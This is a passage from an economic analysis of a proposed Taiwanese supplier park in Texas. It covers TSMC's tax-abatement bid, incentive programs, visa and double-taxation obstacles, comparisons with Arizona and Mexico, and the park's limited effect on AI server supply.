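- TSMC would create 2,099 direct jobs by 2030, and expects average pay of about $136,000 in 2028.

The planned spending would pay for about one fab at the price Bloomberg reported, but the site has room for several more. TSMC may want land for later expansion, as it did in Phoenix, where its plans have grown from $12 billion to $265 billion. Suppliers can't yet count on similar growth in Texas because the first fab there has not been approved.

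The tax break would save TSMC $354.1 million over 20 years, according to a state calculation that GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026) sets out. If the fab were built and fully taxed, the company would pay $759.3 million in school operating taxes. The proposed agreement would reduce that to $405.2 million by halving the taxable value of eligible property from 2032 to 2041. TSMC would still pay a separate tax on the property's full value to cover the school district's debts.

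TSMC calls the tax relief a determining factor and says it might buy a new parcel near its Arizona campus instead. The Arizona option is credible because the company already has workers and suppliers there. But the $354.1 million tax break is about 1.6 percent of the project's cost, and Texas offers it only to projects that would otherwise go elsewhere, so any applicant has good reason to call it decisive.

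The state comptroller has backed the application. The College Station school district will hold a public hearing on December 10, 2026, according to KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026). Both the district and the governor have to approve the agreement. Even if they do, TSMC could decline to build. DIGITIMES's *台積電德州設廠計畫曝光 投資規模估達226億美元* (2026) reports that the dates are only plans and that the company has not made its final investment decision.

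### Can a small supplier get the same tax break?

TSMC applied under the Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation (JETI) program. The Texas State Auditor's Office describes it as a ten-year cut in school operating taxes for companies that create a minimum number of jobs and invest a minimum amount. The program replaced an older one that expired at the end of 2022. Community Impact (2024) reported that manufacturing qualifies and that the state reimburses school districts for the lost revenue.

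The usual cut is 50 percent of a project's taxable value. Grand Prairie Economic Development's *Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation (JETI)* notes that projects in Opportunity Zones, areas that the federal government has marked for investment, can get another 25 percentage points. The minimums depend on the county's population:

| County population | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs |
|---|---|---|
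| At least 750,000 | $200 million | 75 |
| 250,000 to 749,999 | $100 million | 50 |
| 100,000 to 249,999 | $50 million | 35 |
| Under 100,000 | $20 million | 10 |

A small supplier would have no realistic chance of qualifying in Houston, Dallas, Fort Worth or El Paso, because they are all in counties with more than 750,000 people. In Brazos County, it would need to invest $50 million. In neighboring Grimes County, which has about 30,000 people, a $20 million plant with 10 employees might qualify if it also met the program's wage rules.

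The program mostly attracts much bigger projects. For example, the Texas Governor's Office's *JETI Public Listing* (2026) includes a $1.175 billion paper mill in Orange, in southeast Texas, which stands to save about $31 million and has to create only 10 jobs.

A small supplier would gain much less. If it installed $20 million of machines in a district with an operating tax of 0.7 percent, its full tax would be $140,000 a year. Halving the taxable value would save $70,000 a year, or $700,000 over ten years. The real saving would be smaller because machines lose value as they age, and the company would also have to pay for the application and years of reporting.

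Timing could also be a problem in a park. According to the comptroller's Terafab recommendation, buildings that exist when the company signs its agreement do not qualify for the tax break, and neither do machines already in use. If TEEMA put up standard factory buildings before finding tenants, a tenant could claim the break only on what it added. The park's owner could easily meet the investment minimum on its own, but it is unclear whether a landlord would count as a manufacturer.

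Two other Texas incentives suit small firms better. One is the Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund (TSIF), which gives grants for chip projects. The *Announced TSIF Public Listing* from the Texas Governor's Office shows a $250 million grant to Samsung for a $4.73 billion project in Taylor. It also lists a $1.3 million grant to Yerico Manufacturing, which supplies chip materials and services. Yerico is investing $13.1 million in Elgin, near Austin, and expects to create 30 jobs. Its grant covers about 10 percent of its project, while Samsung's covers about 5 percent.

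The fund is for semiconductors, so a company that makes server chassis or coolant pipes probably would not qualify. But these companies are the most likely first tenants, because their customers are already in Texas.

Cities and counties can also agree to reduce their own property taxes under Chapter 312 of the state tax code. Each decides which projects to help, and the state sets no minimum investment. WTAW's *Brazos County Economic Development Agreement Update Includes Three Technology Projects* described three such agreements for projects that had not begun construction. Like the Terafab agreements, these show that a company can secure a tax break long before it commits to a factory.

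### Texas, Arizona or Mexico?

By July 2026, Texas had become the front-runner for an overseas science park, according to *Texas emerges as frontrunner for Taiwan firms* (Tu, 2026). The state's main advantage for small suppliers is its server plants. It also has several chipmakers, and Taiwan has built contacts in Dallas, where 155 Taiwanese companies exhibited at a trade show in September.

Arizona is better for suppliers that need access to TSMC, and its incentives are also open to smaller companies. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *Qualified Facility Annual Report CY25* lists tax credits from a single program ranging from $30 million for TSMC to $30,000 for Paxauris. In Texas, a small firm in a large county cannot use the JETI incentive program.

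Wages are much lower in Mexico, which matters most for labor-intensive work such as assembling cables. Foxconn, Wiwynn and other Taiwanese companies also have plants in Ciudad Juárez, across the border from El Paso. TEEMA's planned park in Sonora would add another base near Arizona. However, a supplier in Mexico has to send its parts through customs, and the duty may depend on where its materials came from. Its engineers may also have to cross the border to fix a problem in Texas.

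A cable maker might therefore choose Juárez, and a company that cleans parts might choose Phoenix. A company that installs and repairs cooling systems would have the best reason to be in Texas. Few small firms could afford to operate in all three places.

### Distances within Texas

A supplier in the park would not be close to every customer in Texas. The table gives approximate road distances in miles from four possible sites for the park, none of which TEEMA has publicly proposed.

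| Park near | Foxconn | Wistron | Pegatron and Compal | Wiwynn | TSMC's proposed site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Local | 260 | 160 | 730 | 100 |
| Fort Worth | 260 | Local | 170 | 600 | 190 |
| College Station | 100 | 190 | 90 | 650 | Local |
| El Paso | 730 | 600 | 560 | Local | 650 |

College Station is the best compromise if TSMC builds there, since Foxconn, Pegatron and Compal are all within about 100 miles. Giroud and colleagues found no clear productivity gain from a large new plant beyond that distance. Without TSMC, Houston would be an easier choice because it has the largest group of server plants.

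This makes the reported land deal harder to judge. When Bloomberg reported in October that Taiwan had secured land for the park, press reports still placed TSMC's possible fabs near Dallas. If the planners chose a site there to be close to TSMC, that site could now be about a three-hour drive from the proposed fab. The change would matter much less if they chose it for Wistron.

### Who could place an order, and when?

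Foxconn, Wistron, Wiwynn and Pegatron could buy from the park's tenants once the tenants had products to sell. Texas Instruments and Samsung's Austin fab could too, although they are not the customers Kung described. Compal and Samsung's Taylor fab should be able to buy from the tenants in 2027 if they keep to their schedules. TSMC's Texas fab would not need large amounts of chemicals until about 2031, and Terafab has no reliable date.

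Most small suppliers to TSMC therefore have little reason to be among the park's first tenants. An acid plant that opened there in 2029 could wait two years for TSMC's first large order, or much longer if TSMC chose Arizona. Cleanroom builders are an exception because TSMC would need them during construction, but they too would have to wait for its final decision.

Even the server makers might not buy from the park. Their plants use parts from existing suppliers, many of them in Asia, and none of these companies has publicly promised to buy from the park.

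## What could stop a small Taiwanese supplier from moving?

The main obstacle is the long-term cost of running an American plant, and a shared park could lower only part of it. In June 2026, TSS Holdings and an alliance of 18 Taiwanese makers of chip materials, components and equipment named long-term operating costs as the chief problem for small suppliers (Huang, 2026, *TSS Holdings warns long-term US operating costs are the main barrier*). A park could help more with land, buildings and permits. It could help somewhat with orders, workers and visas, but not with double taxation.

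### Why suppliers delayed their Arizona plants

TSMC's suppliers in Arizona have already faced most of these obstacles. *TSMC, Intel suppliers delay U.S. plants on surging costs, labor crunch* (Cheng and Li, March 2024) reported that at least five chemical and material makers had delayed plants there. LCY Chemical, Solvay, KPPC Advanced Chemicals and Topco Scientific had postponed construction, and Chang Chun had greatly reduced its plans. All five had bought land in Casa Grande, southeast of Phoenix, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chemical and material suppliers for TSMC and Intel pause Arizona construction plans*. Executives said a plant in Arizona would cost four or five times as much as one in Asia.

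LCY decided to ship chemicals by sea at first because its head thought making them in Asia was more efficient, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and TSMC face chip fab construction delays and supplier woes*. The suppliers also blamed slow progress at TSMC and Intel, TrendForce reported. Fortune (2023) reported that TSMC had put off production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers. The delay left its suppliers short of orders.

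A park would not have solved that problem, since these companies already had land near two very large customers. It could have reduced the risk only by giving them more customers, as a Texas site near Samsung and Texas Instruments might.

### What had changed by 2026

TSMC's first Arizona fab was contributing to profits by July 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company planned to move equipment into the second fab in the last quarter of that year and into the third in September 2027. Suppliers could plan around those dates, and more of them began to invest.

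Some of their projects were small. Cica-Huntek, which makes systems for chip factories, opened a Phoenix facility in July after investing about $8 million (Chen, 2026, *Cica-Huntek opens Arizona plant to support advanced chip manufacturing in the US*). The same month, Uangyih, which sells air-treatment systems and wastewater materials, paid $20.4 million for a 107,400-square-foot building in the suburb of Surprise (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026, *Taiwan semiconductor supplier snags 107,400-square-foot Surprise building for $20.4M*). In October, Gudeng, whose products protect and carry wafers, opened its first US plant, in Glendale (Williams, 2026, *Taiwan-based Gudeng Aerospace opens first U.S. manufacturing facility in Glendale*). It is unclear how many of the five companies that paused their projects in 2024 have since restarted them.

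Private developers have built or planned several parks for these suppliers. The busiest is Mack Innovation Park in north Phoenix, which the city designated as one of three supplier sites for TSMC, according to CommercialSearch. United Integrated Services, a Taiwanese engineering firm, bought 29 acres there for $41 million and plans a 480,000-square-foot facility, according to AZ Central's *Another semiconductor company to buy land in north Phoenix near TSMC* (2026). Phoenix Business Journal's *Taiwan-based firms acquire land at Mack Innovation Park amid TSMC buildout* (2026) reported that three more Taiwanese companies bought a total of 41.7 acres in August for about $48 million.

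These prices work out to between $1.1 million and $1.4 million an acre. Sunlit, a Taiwanese chemical maker that came earlier, paid $8.2 million for 17 acres in the same park, or about $480,000 an acre. Undeveloped land can be far cheaper. In 2024, Mack Real Estate Group and a partner won 2,300 acres beside TSMC's campus with a bid of $56.3 million, or about $24,500 an acre (Malone Méndez, 2026, *Mack Real Estate moves on more Phoenix land near chipmaker*). Its buyers have to add roads and utilities and wait years for tenants, so the price difference is not all profit.

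TEEMA could save its tenants a lot of money by buying land early and passing on the lower price. If it waited until TSMC had committed to Texas and then paid $1.15 million an acre, the land alone for a 1,500-acre park would cost about $1.7 billion, most of the ministry's lower estimate of $2 billion.

In Arizona, as in Texas, suppliers have moved without a national project. CoStar's *Developers target TSMC’s suppliers for planned Phoenix industrial park* (2026) reports that the developers of the 2,300-acre site plan seven industrial buildings of 43,000 to 203,000 square feet. *Developer building north Phoenix industrial park to support TSMC* (Raymundo, 2026) reports that a second developer's park will have four buildings, the smallest about 189,000 square feet. Even 43,000 square feet is a lot for a workshop with 20 employees. TEEMA could serve such firms better by offering smaller units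 and help with paperwork than by copying what private developers already build.

### Higher wages and building costs

As a rough comparison, a production worker in American manufacturing earns about $62,000 a year, while the average in Taiwanese manufacturing is about $25,000. A plant with 100 workers would pay an extra $3.7 million a year in wages in Texas, before health insurance. If it sold $50 million of parts a year, the extra wages would equal 7.4 percent of sales.

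At the current general tariff of 10 percent, shipping the same parts from Taiwan would cost at most $5 million a year in duty. Higher wages in Texas would cancel out about three-quarters of the saving from avoiding that duty, and the company would still have to pay duty on imported materials. If automation let the company employ 50 workers instead of 100, the extra wage bill would fall to $1.85 million, though it would have to buy more machines. Taiwan News also described automation as the answer to American labor costs and reported that Foxconn was considering humanoid robots for a Texas server plant.

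A park could not lower wages, and it might raise them if its tenants competed for the same technicians. Greenstone and colleagues found a similar rise in labor costs around the large new plants they studied.

Building costs are easier to reduce. If a plant that costs $10 million in Taiwan cost $40 million in Texas, repaying the extra $30 million over ten years at 7 percent interest would cost about $4.3 million a year. One contractor building 20 similar factories could reuse designs and buy materials in bulk. But the executives who complained in 2024 were building chemical plants, which need special tanks, pipes and safety systems, so standard buildings would save them less than they would save a maker of cables or server chassis.

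### Can suppliers find enough skilled workers?

The American chip industry could be short nearly 157,000 workers by 2030, according to a report summarized in *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays* (Hsiao, 2026). Small suppliers, which usually pay less and are less well known, would compete with TSMC and Samsung for many of the same workers.

TSMC also had management problems in Arizona. Fortune described clashes between American trainees and veteran staff used to top-down leadership. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, responded that people unwilling to be on duty should not be in the industry. That attitude would be riskier for a supplier with 30 employees, because a few resignations could stop a production line.

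Tenants could share training. A community college is unlikely to create a course for one company that needs three coolant technicians, but it might create one for 20 companies that together need 60. The course would reduce the shortage, although tenants might then hire the graduates away from one another.

Texas has more construction workers than Arizona. DIGITIMES reported that TSMC had to bring workers to Arizona from states such as Texas at high cost. Texas's advantage could shrink if TSMC builds in Brazos County, since that project would need many of the same workers. The park would probably cost less if it were built before the project's peak in 2029.

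### Permits and consultants

TSMC spent about $35 million on consultants to meet American regulations in Arizona, according to DIGITIMES. A small supplier would need much less advice, but the cost would still be large for a company of its size. If Cica-Huntek had needed $500,000 of consulting, for example, that would have been about 6 percent of its investment.

TEEMA's planned single office could therefore save small firms a significant amount of money. It could also get drainage and wastewater approvals for the whole site before the first tenant arrived. A company that uses acid would still need its own approvals, which regulators could refuse.

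In May 2026 Yeh Chun-hsien of the National Development Council said that TSMC's main difficulties in Arizona were utilities, regulation, visa delays and labor shortages, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). The main difficulty for the smaller suppliers in the alliance was high operating costs, which were not among TSMC's four. TSMC can charge Nvidia more for a chip made in Arizona, but a cable maker usually has competitors that will take the order at the old price.

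### Which visas cover installation work?

A new plant often needs Taiwanese engineers for a few weeks or months to install machines and train local staff. The table lists these engineers' main options.

| Route | Suitable for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| B-1 business visa | Installing or repairing equipment bought from a foreign company, or training Americans to do so | The sales contract must require the work, pay must come from abroad, and visitors cannot do construction work |
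| Visa waiver | The same work on a short trip | 90 days, with no extension |
| L-1 visa | Managers and specialists transferring to an American branch | At least one year with the company abroad during the previous three |
| E-2 visa | Investors, managers and essential staff | Taiwanese nationals must own at least half of a business with a substantial investment |
| H-1B visa | Professional jobs that require a degree | Annual lottery; a $100,000 fee on many new petitions from September 2025 |

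The B-1 visa suits a machine maker that sends an engineer to set up equipment it has sold. It is less clearly available to a supplier that ships used machines to its own Texas plant, because there may be no sale. The supplier might need a formal contract between the parent company and its American subsidiary, or L-1 or E-2 visas for the engineers.

### What the Georgia raid showed

On September 4, 2025, immigration agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Ellabell, Georgia. They detained 475 people, including more than 300 South Koreans. Many of the Koreans had come on B-1 visas or the visa waiver to install equipment. US officials said they were working illegally, while lawyers for some of them said their work was allowed. The Guardian obtained a government record showing that officials knew at least one worker had a valid visa and had not violated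 it, but required him to leave anyway.

LG said 47 of the detainees were its own employees and about 250 worked for its equipment suppliers. Small subcontractors therefore faced the greatest disruption, though they did not control the site. Hyundai's chief executive expected the raid to delay the plant by at least two to three months. A delay that long could cost a small supplier its first year's profit.

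Later that month, American officials confirmed to South Korea that B-1 visitors and people traveling on the visa waiver could install, service and repair equipment. The US embassy in Seoul set up a desk to help Korean investors with visas. These steps clarified the existing rules but did not create a new visa. The same rules apply to Taiwanese engineers, but delays have continued. In July 2026, 吳 reported that work visas took an average of six months at the American Institute in Taiwan, which acts as the US embassy.

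TEEMA's office could reduce the risk by checking contracts, keeping records of what each visitor does and arranging for local electricians to do any construction work. It could also ask the Ministry of Economic Affairs to raise delays with American officials. But it could not issue visas or stop a raid, so a cautious tenant would apply for them early and leave several months of slack in its schedule.

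### Why double taxation remains

The United States has no tax treaty with Taiwan, so it withholds 30 percent of dividends that an American subsidiary pays to its Taiwanese parent. A bill, H.R. 33, would reduce the rate to 10 percent for most parent companies. The table shows the effect on $1 million of profit from a Texas plant, excluding state tax.

| | Now | Under H.R. 33 |
|---|---|---|
| US corporate tax at 21 percent | $210,000 | $210,000 |
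| US tax withheld from the dividend | $237,000 | $79,000 |
| Further tax in Taiwan | $0 | $79,000 |
| Left for the parent company | $553,000 | $632,000 |

The parent gains only $79,000 because Taiwan taxes the dividend at 20 percent and gives credit for the tax the United States has withheld. When the American tax falls, Taiwan collects part of the difference. A supplier that reinvests all its profit in Texas pays no dividend, so the problem may not affect it for years. It matters sooner to an owner who needs money from the Texas plant to repay loans in Taiwan.

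The House of Representatives passed the bill 423–1 in January 2025, but the Senate had not acted when business groups appealed on November 17, 2026, for a vote. TEEMA signed their letter, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) published. Taiwan's foreign ministry said in July that the bill was stuck in the Senate Finance Committee because one senator opposed all tax bills, according to 吳.

If the Senate does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the House will have to start again. An expert quoted in CNA's *專家：AI推升台對美出口 避免雙重課稅明年有望推進* (2026) was optimistic about progress in 2027. 吳 reported that Alexander Yui, Taiwan's representative in Washington, said relief from double taxation was especially important for smaller companies. Larger ones may be able to own American subsidiaries through a country that has a tax treaty with the United States, although anti-abuse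 rules limit this. A park could only lobby for relief on its tenants' behalf.

### Foxconn's shrinking project in Wisconsin

A supplier also has to judge whether its customer will build what it has announced. In 2017 Foxconn promised to invest $10 billion in a display factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and create up to 13,000 jobs. A revised agreement in 2021 reduced the investment to $672 million and the jobs to 1,454.

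Wisconsin had tied its tax credits to hiring and spending, so it avoided most of the planned cost and cut the maximum credits from $2.85 billion to $80 million. Local governments had less protection because they had already bought land and built roads and water lines. Corning, the expected glass supplier, never built its proposed plant nearby.

Microsoft bought much of the site from 2023 onward for data centers, on which it plans to spend more than $7 billion. Foxconn kept a smaller operation there that makes data center hardware, and in November 2025 it promised another $569 million and 1,374 jobs. The land and utilities were useful to a later buyer, but that would have done little to help a display supplier.

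Foxconn's Texas plants already make servers, but the company's future expansion is less certain. A supplier should therefore size its first factory for orders it can get now.

### Power and water in Texas

GlobalWafers' chair, Hsu Hsiu-lan, cited abundant and affordable power as a major advantage of Texas, Taiwan News reported. Industrial customers there pay roughly half as much per unit of electricity as those in Taiwan. The saving matters more to a company that runs furnaces than to one that assembles cables.

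Power reliability is a bigger concern. During the winter storm of February 2021, Samsung's Austin fab lost power and took more than a month to return to normal production. The shutdown cost Samsung at least 300 billion won (about $270 million). A park could share backup generators and batteries, which would protect a small tenant from short outages for less than the cost of buying its own equipment. Powering the whole site for several days would be much more expensive.

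Connecting the park to the grid may take time. A 2025 Texas law sets stricter connection rules for sites that use at least 75 megawatts. If 200 tenants used half a megawatt each, the park would need 100 megawatts. It is unclear whether regulators would treat the park as one large customer or many small ones.

Water is often a local problem even when the state has enough. In *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Pollard and Brown (2026) estimate that TSMC's three fabs in Phoenix would use 6 billion gallons a year, about 0.26 percent of Arizona's total. A statewide shortage is therefore an unconvincing objection to the fabs, but a particular utility might still be unable to supply them. TEEMA could reduce the risk by choosing a site with spare supply and building a shared plant to recycle wastewater. Parts cleaners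 and chemical makers would benefit most.

### Would Hinojosa's pause affect factories?

Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused environmental permits for data centers in September 2026, and the state environmental agency had resumed issuing them by November 16 (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants a new pause that lasts until the legislature passes stronger protections for communities. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and could replace Abbott's directives immediately, but new laws generally would not take effect until September.

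Her pause would not apply directly to factories. She also wants to make data centers' water contracts unenforceable if they threaten a community's supply, and to require union labor on data center projects (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*), but neither proposal mentions factories.

Factories could still face some side effects. After some data center permits were issued during Abbott's pause, the environmental agency shut down its electronic filing system for construction permits and required paper applications. If the paper requirement applied to all applicants, an ordinary factory could have faced the same delay. TSMC's tax agreement also needs the governor's approval, so Hinojosa could end up making that decision if Abbott does not make it first. But a pause could also leave more transformers, electricians and grid capacity for factories.

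The larger effect would be on demand for servers. Texas accounts for about a quarter of planned American AI infrastructure, according to a CNN figure cited by Bickerton. A pause that delayed one-third of that construction by a year would affect about 8 percent of the national total. Server orders would probably fall by less, because cloud companies could put some of the machines in other states and the Texas plants could ship them there.

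Data centers install servers late in construction, so those already being built should support server orders in 2027. A long pause on new projects would reduce demand later, perhaps just as the park's first tenants were opening.

A change in Texas tax law could also discourage a move. Mesa reports that 23 state senators support repealing the sales tax exemption for large data centers. Without the exemption, an operator could owe the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on its servers, or $187,500 on a $3 million rack.

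Opposition to data centers also extends well beyond Texas. New York paused approvals for the largest ones in July. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and in 40 of them they supported restrictions or opposed development. If many states limit construction at once, server makers will have fewer places to send their servers, and a supplier in Texas could lose orders even if Hinojosa's pause is short.

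## What would the park change for AI hardware, the United States and Taiwan?

If small suppliers overcame those obstacles and filled the park, Texas plants could probably finish and repair AI servers faster. But the tenants would not make advanced chips or memory, so the park would do little to ease the main shortages of late 2026. The United States would still get most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. Taiwan would lose some factories and engineers, though far fewer than it could lose through TSMC's expansion abroad.

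### Would the park ease the shortage of AI hardware?

Nvidia cannot make as much as its customers want to buy. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to 100 percent growth in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but supply would allow only about 70 percent. When an analyst asked which shortages were most acute, Jensen Huang did not rank them and said "our entire supply chain is challenged".

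The 70 percent is a growth rate, though Ehsan read it as the share of demand that Nvidia could fill. For every $100 of hardware Nvidia sells this year, its customers want $200 next year and it can supply $170, or 85 percent of demand. On December 1 Kress said that revenue should grow about 75 percent, slightly more than the earlier outlook, and that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

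Kress said in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027. SK Hynix, one of the three main memory makers, plans to double its wafer capacity over five years but has warned that shortages could last well into the next decade, according to TechRadar's *We have supply for very, very robust growth*. Huang said that data center builders often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead.

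The table lists the main inputs and what a park of small suppliers could do about each.

| Input | Main suppliers | What the park could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Help a nearby fab lose less time to repairs |
| Advanced packaging, which joins AI chips to their memory | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Very little |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Very little |
| Power and data center sites | Utilities and developers | Nothing, and it would need some of the same electricians and transformers |
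| Cooling parts, chassis and cables | Many smaller firms, mostly in Asia | Add capacity and speed up repairs |

An AI server rack needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one limits output. If suppliers can deliver enough chips for 1,000 racks a week, enough memory for 850 and enough cooling parts for 950, server makers can finish only 850. Doubling the supply of cooling parts would not increase output without more memory.

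It is unclear whether any of the parts the tenants would make were scarce enough to limit output in late 2026. Huang's remark covered the whole supply chain, but he was also urging his suppliers to expand. Neither he nor Kress named chassis, cables or cooling parts as a problem.

Timing also limits how much the park can ease the supply shortage. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until January 2028, but TEEMA intended to finish planning the park at the end of 2026 and only then start raising money. Few tenants could build a plant and win a customer's approval in the year between those dates. If the shortage ends soon after January 2028, most plants would open just as customers regained the power to bargain over prices.

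Newcomers may also find that Nvidia has already chosen its main suppliers. Kress said in November that Nvidia's supply agreements ran through the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Those agreements probably cover chips and memory more than sheet metal, so a chassis maker could still win orders from Foxconn or Wistron.

The park could be more useful for avoiding delays. Huang said he had heard that buyers now earn back their investment in less than a year. At that rate, a $3 million rack brings in at least $58,000 a week, so a supplier that replaces a leaking pipe in one day instead of seven saves the rack's owner about $49,000. The actual saving may be lower, because Huang sells the racks and his information was secondhand, but even a quarter of $49,000 would be much more than the price of the pipe.

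Companies are already putting new AI systems into production faster without a park. Kerravala writes that the big cloud companies did so with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

### One park beside the AI industry's budget

A $4 billion park would be very small by the standards of AI spending. The comparison below uses the top of the ministry's range.

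| Compared with | Amount | $4 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | 3.5% |
| Nvidia's supply commitments on that date | $390 billion | 1.0% |
| Capital spending by the five largest cloud companies in 2026 | Nearly $800 billion | 0.5% |
| The same companies' expected spending in 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 0.3% |

The revenue figure comes from Nvidia's November results, and the figure for the cloud companies' spending comes from the August call. Nvidia's supply commitments, which Ehsan had put at $279 billion, grew by $111 billion in one quarter, almost 28 times the park's $4 billion price. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

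The park might produce more than its construction cost suggests. If 200 tenants each sold $50 million of parts a year, as in the earlier examples, they would sell $10 billion in total. That is about 2.3 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, annualized from its latest quarter. But many of those parts would replace imports, so total supply would grow by less than that.

Parts from Texas would also usually cost more. Ehsan suggests that Nvidia's high margins leave room to pass the extra cost on to customers. Nvidia made about 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales in the third quarter, though it expected memory prices to reduce that to 71 or 72 cents in the fourth. But server makers buy many of the chassis and cables themselves, and their margins are much thinner. A tenant would have to convince Foxconn that faster delivery was worth the higher price, unless Nvidia or a cloud company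 agreed to pay the difference.

### Which steps would still happen in Asia?

A Texas-made server with an American label can still depend on factories in several Asian countries. The table shows where each stage of production takes place, from chip to rack. The locations are approximate, and the last column applies only if the intended suppliers fill the park.

| Step | Main locations now | With a successful park |
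|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips | Taiwan, with some in Phoenix | No change |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | South Korea, with some in Taiwan and Japan | No change |
| Packaging chips with memory | Taiwan | No change |
| Making circuit boards and chip substrates | Taiwan, Japan, China and Southeast Asia | Little change |
| Making power supplies, connectors and cables | Asia and Mexico | Some production in Texas |
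| Making chassis, cold plates and coolant pipes | Asia and Mexico | More production in Texas |
| Assembling servers | Taiwan, Mexico and Texas | Mostly the server makers' choice |
| Installing and testing racks | Texas, Mexico and Asia | Faster repairs in Texas |

News about American production can make the change seem larger than it is. A photograph in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan saved U.S. chip industry* (2026) shows Huang in July signing the first GB300 "superchip" manufactured at Wistron's Texas plant. This superchip is a circuit board that carries several finished processors. Wistron assembles the board but does not make the processors.

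Packaging is the biggest gap in American production. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Phoenix, but its advanced packaging is mostly in Taiwan. Pollard and Brown report that TSMC has started building a packaging plant in Arizona that should open by 2029. Until then, many chips from Phoenix will probably have to cross the Pacific for packaging and come back before Wistron or Foxconn can use them. A park for parts makers would not remove the need for that trip.

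### How much of the world's advanced output comes from Arizona?

Pollard and Brown estimate that Arizona makes about 2.3 percent of the world's advanced chips, measured in wafers. They assume that TSMC's Phoenix fab produces 24,000 wafers a month, the top of its estimated range, and compare that with projected world output for 2026. They also write that Taiwan accounts for more than 90 percent of leading-edge chip manufacturing.

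The estimate implies a world total of about 1 million wafers a month, which must include chips from companies other than TSMC. Arizona's share of TSMC's own advanced output is therefore probably higher than 2.3 percent. But the estimate gives equal weight to wafers made with older and newer processes. In May 2026, the Phoenix fab was using 4- and 5-nanometer processes, while TSMC was already making 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan.

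The share should rise when the second Phoenix fab starts volume production in 2027. In April 2025 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips. TSMC has since enlarged its American plans. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, thinks announced investments could help the United States reach at least 28 percent of world advanced capacity, but that forecast depends on many unfinished fabs.

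None of these shares depends directly on the Texas park, because its tenants would supply fabs rather than run them. The tenants could make American fabs cheaper to operate, which might encourage TSMC to build faster. But the effect is unlikely to be large, since TSMC has expanded in Phoenix for years without such a park.

### What would happen in a blockade or war?

Pollard and Brown cite estimates that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cost the world economy $2.7 trillion (Institute for Economics & Peace) and an all-out war $10 trillion (Bloomberg Economics). Much of the loss would come from a shortage of chips. A $4 billion park would be a small expense by comparison if it kept up the supply of AI servers during a conflict, but on its own it could do so only for a short time.

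If the Texas server makers held six weeks' supply of finished AI chips when a blockade began, they could work at full speed for those six weeks, helped by parts from the park. After that they would need chips from Phoenix. If Phoenix could supply 10 percent of what they needed, their output would fall by 90 percent, however many chassis the park's tenants could make. Output could fall further if the blockade began before Arizona's packaging plants opened and no company elsewhere could package the chips.

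The park would be more useful for keeping existing data centers running. Racks already in the United States would still need pumps, hoses and power parts, and a local plant could make them if it had the materials. The park would also help in a smaller crisis, such as a port strike or a Chinese export ban on a particular cable, that cut off supplies of a cheap component but not of chips.

Companies that supply fabs could do more for American security than companies that make server parts. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off any chemicals that TSMC's Arizona fabs still get from there. A firm that purified those chemicals or made spare parts in the United States could help the fabs keep running. That is a good reason to subsidize such firms, but most of them could supply the fabs better from Arizona than from Texas.

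A plant in Texas might still depend on its parent company in Taiwan for engineers, designs or cash, which the parent might be unable to send during a war. American customers could reduce this risk by asking tenants to keep drawings, software and trained staff in Texas, though a small company may hesitate to put its trade secrets in two places.

### Jobs and local purchasing in Texas

Neither the ministry nor TEEMA appears to have published an estimate of the jobs, wages or local purchasing that the park would bring, and Taipei Times gave none in its account of the ministry's October statement. The available job forecasts are for much larger projects. Pollard and Brown cite industry estimates that projects supported by the federal CHIPS Act would create 70,000 factory jobs and 122,000 construction jobs, but they advise policymakers to treat such numbers with caution.

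Two companies' plans in Texas suggest that estimates of how many jobs the park would create could vary widely. Yerico, the small chip supplier in Elgin, expects 30 jobs from an investment of $13.1 million, or one for every $437,000. TSMC expects 2,099 jobs from its $22.6 billion project, or one for every $10.8 million. If the park's 200 tenants invested $20 million each, they would create about 9,200 jobs at Yerico's ratio and about 370 at TSMC's.

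Yerico is the closer match because the park is for small firms, whereas a fab spends most of its money on expensive machines. If 9,200 jobs paid $62,000 a year, roughly the average for American factory workers, annual wages would total about $570 million. Texas would gain less than that because some of those workers would leave other jobs, and the gain would shrink further if the park did not fill.

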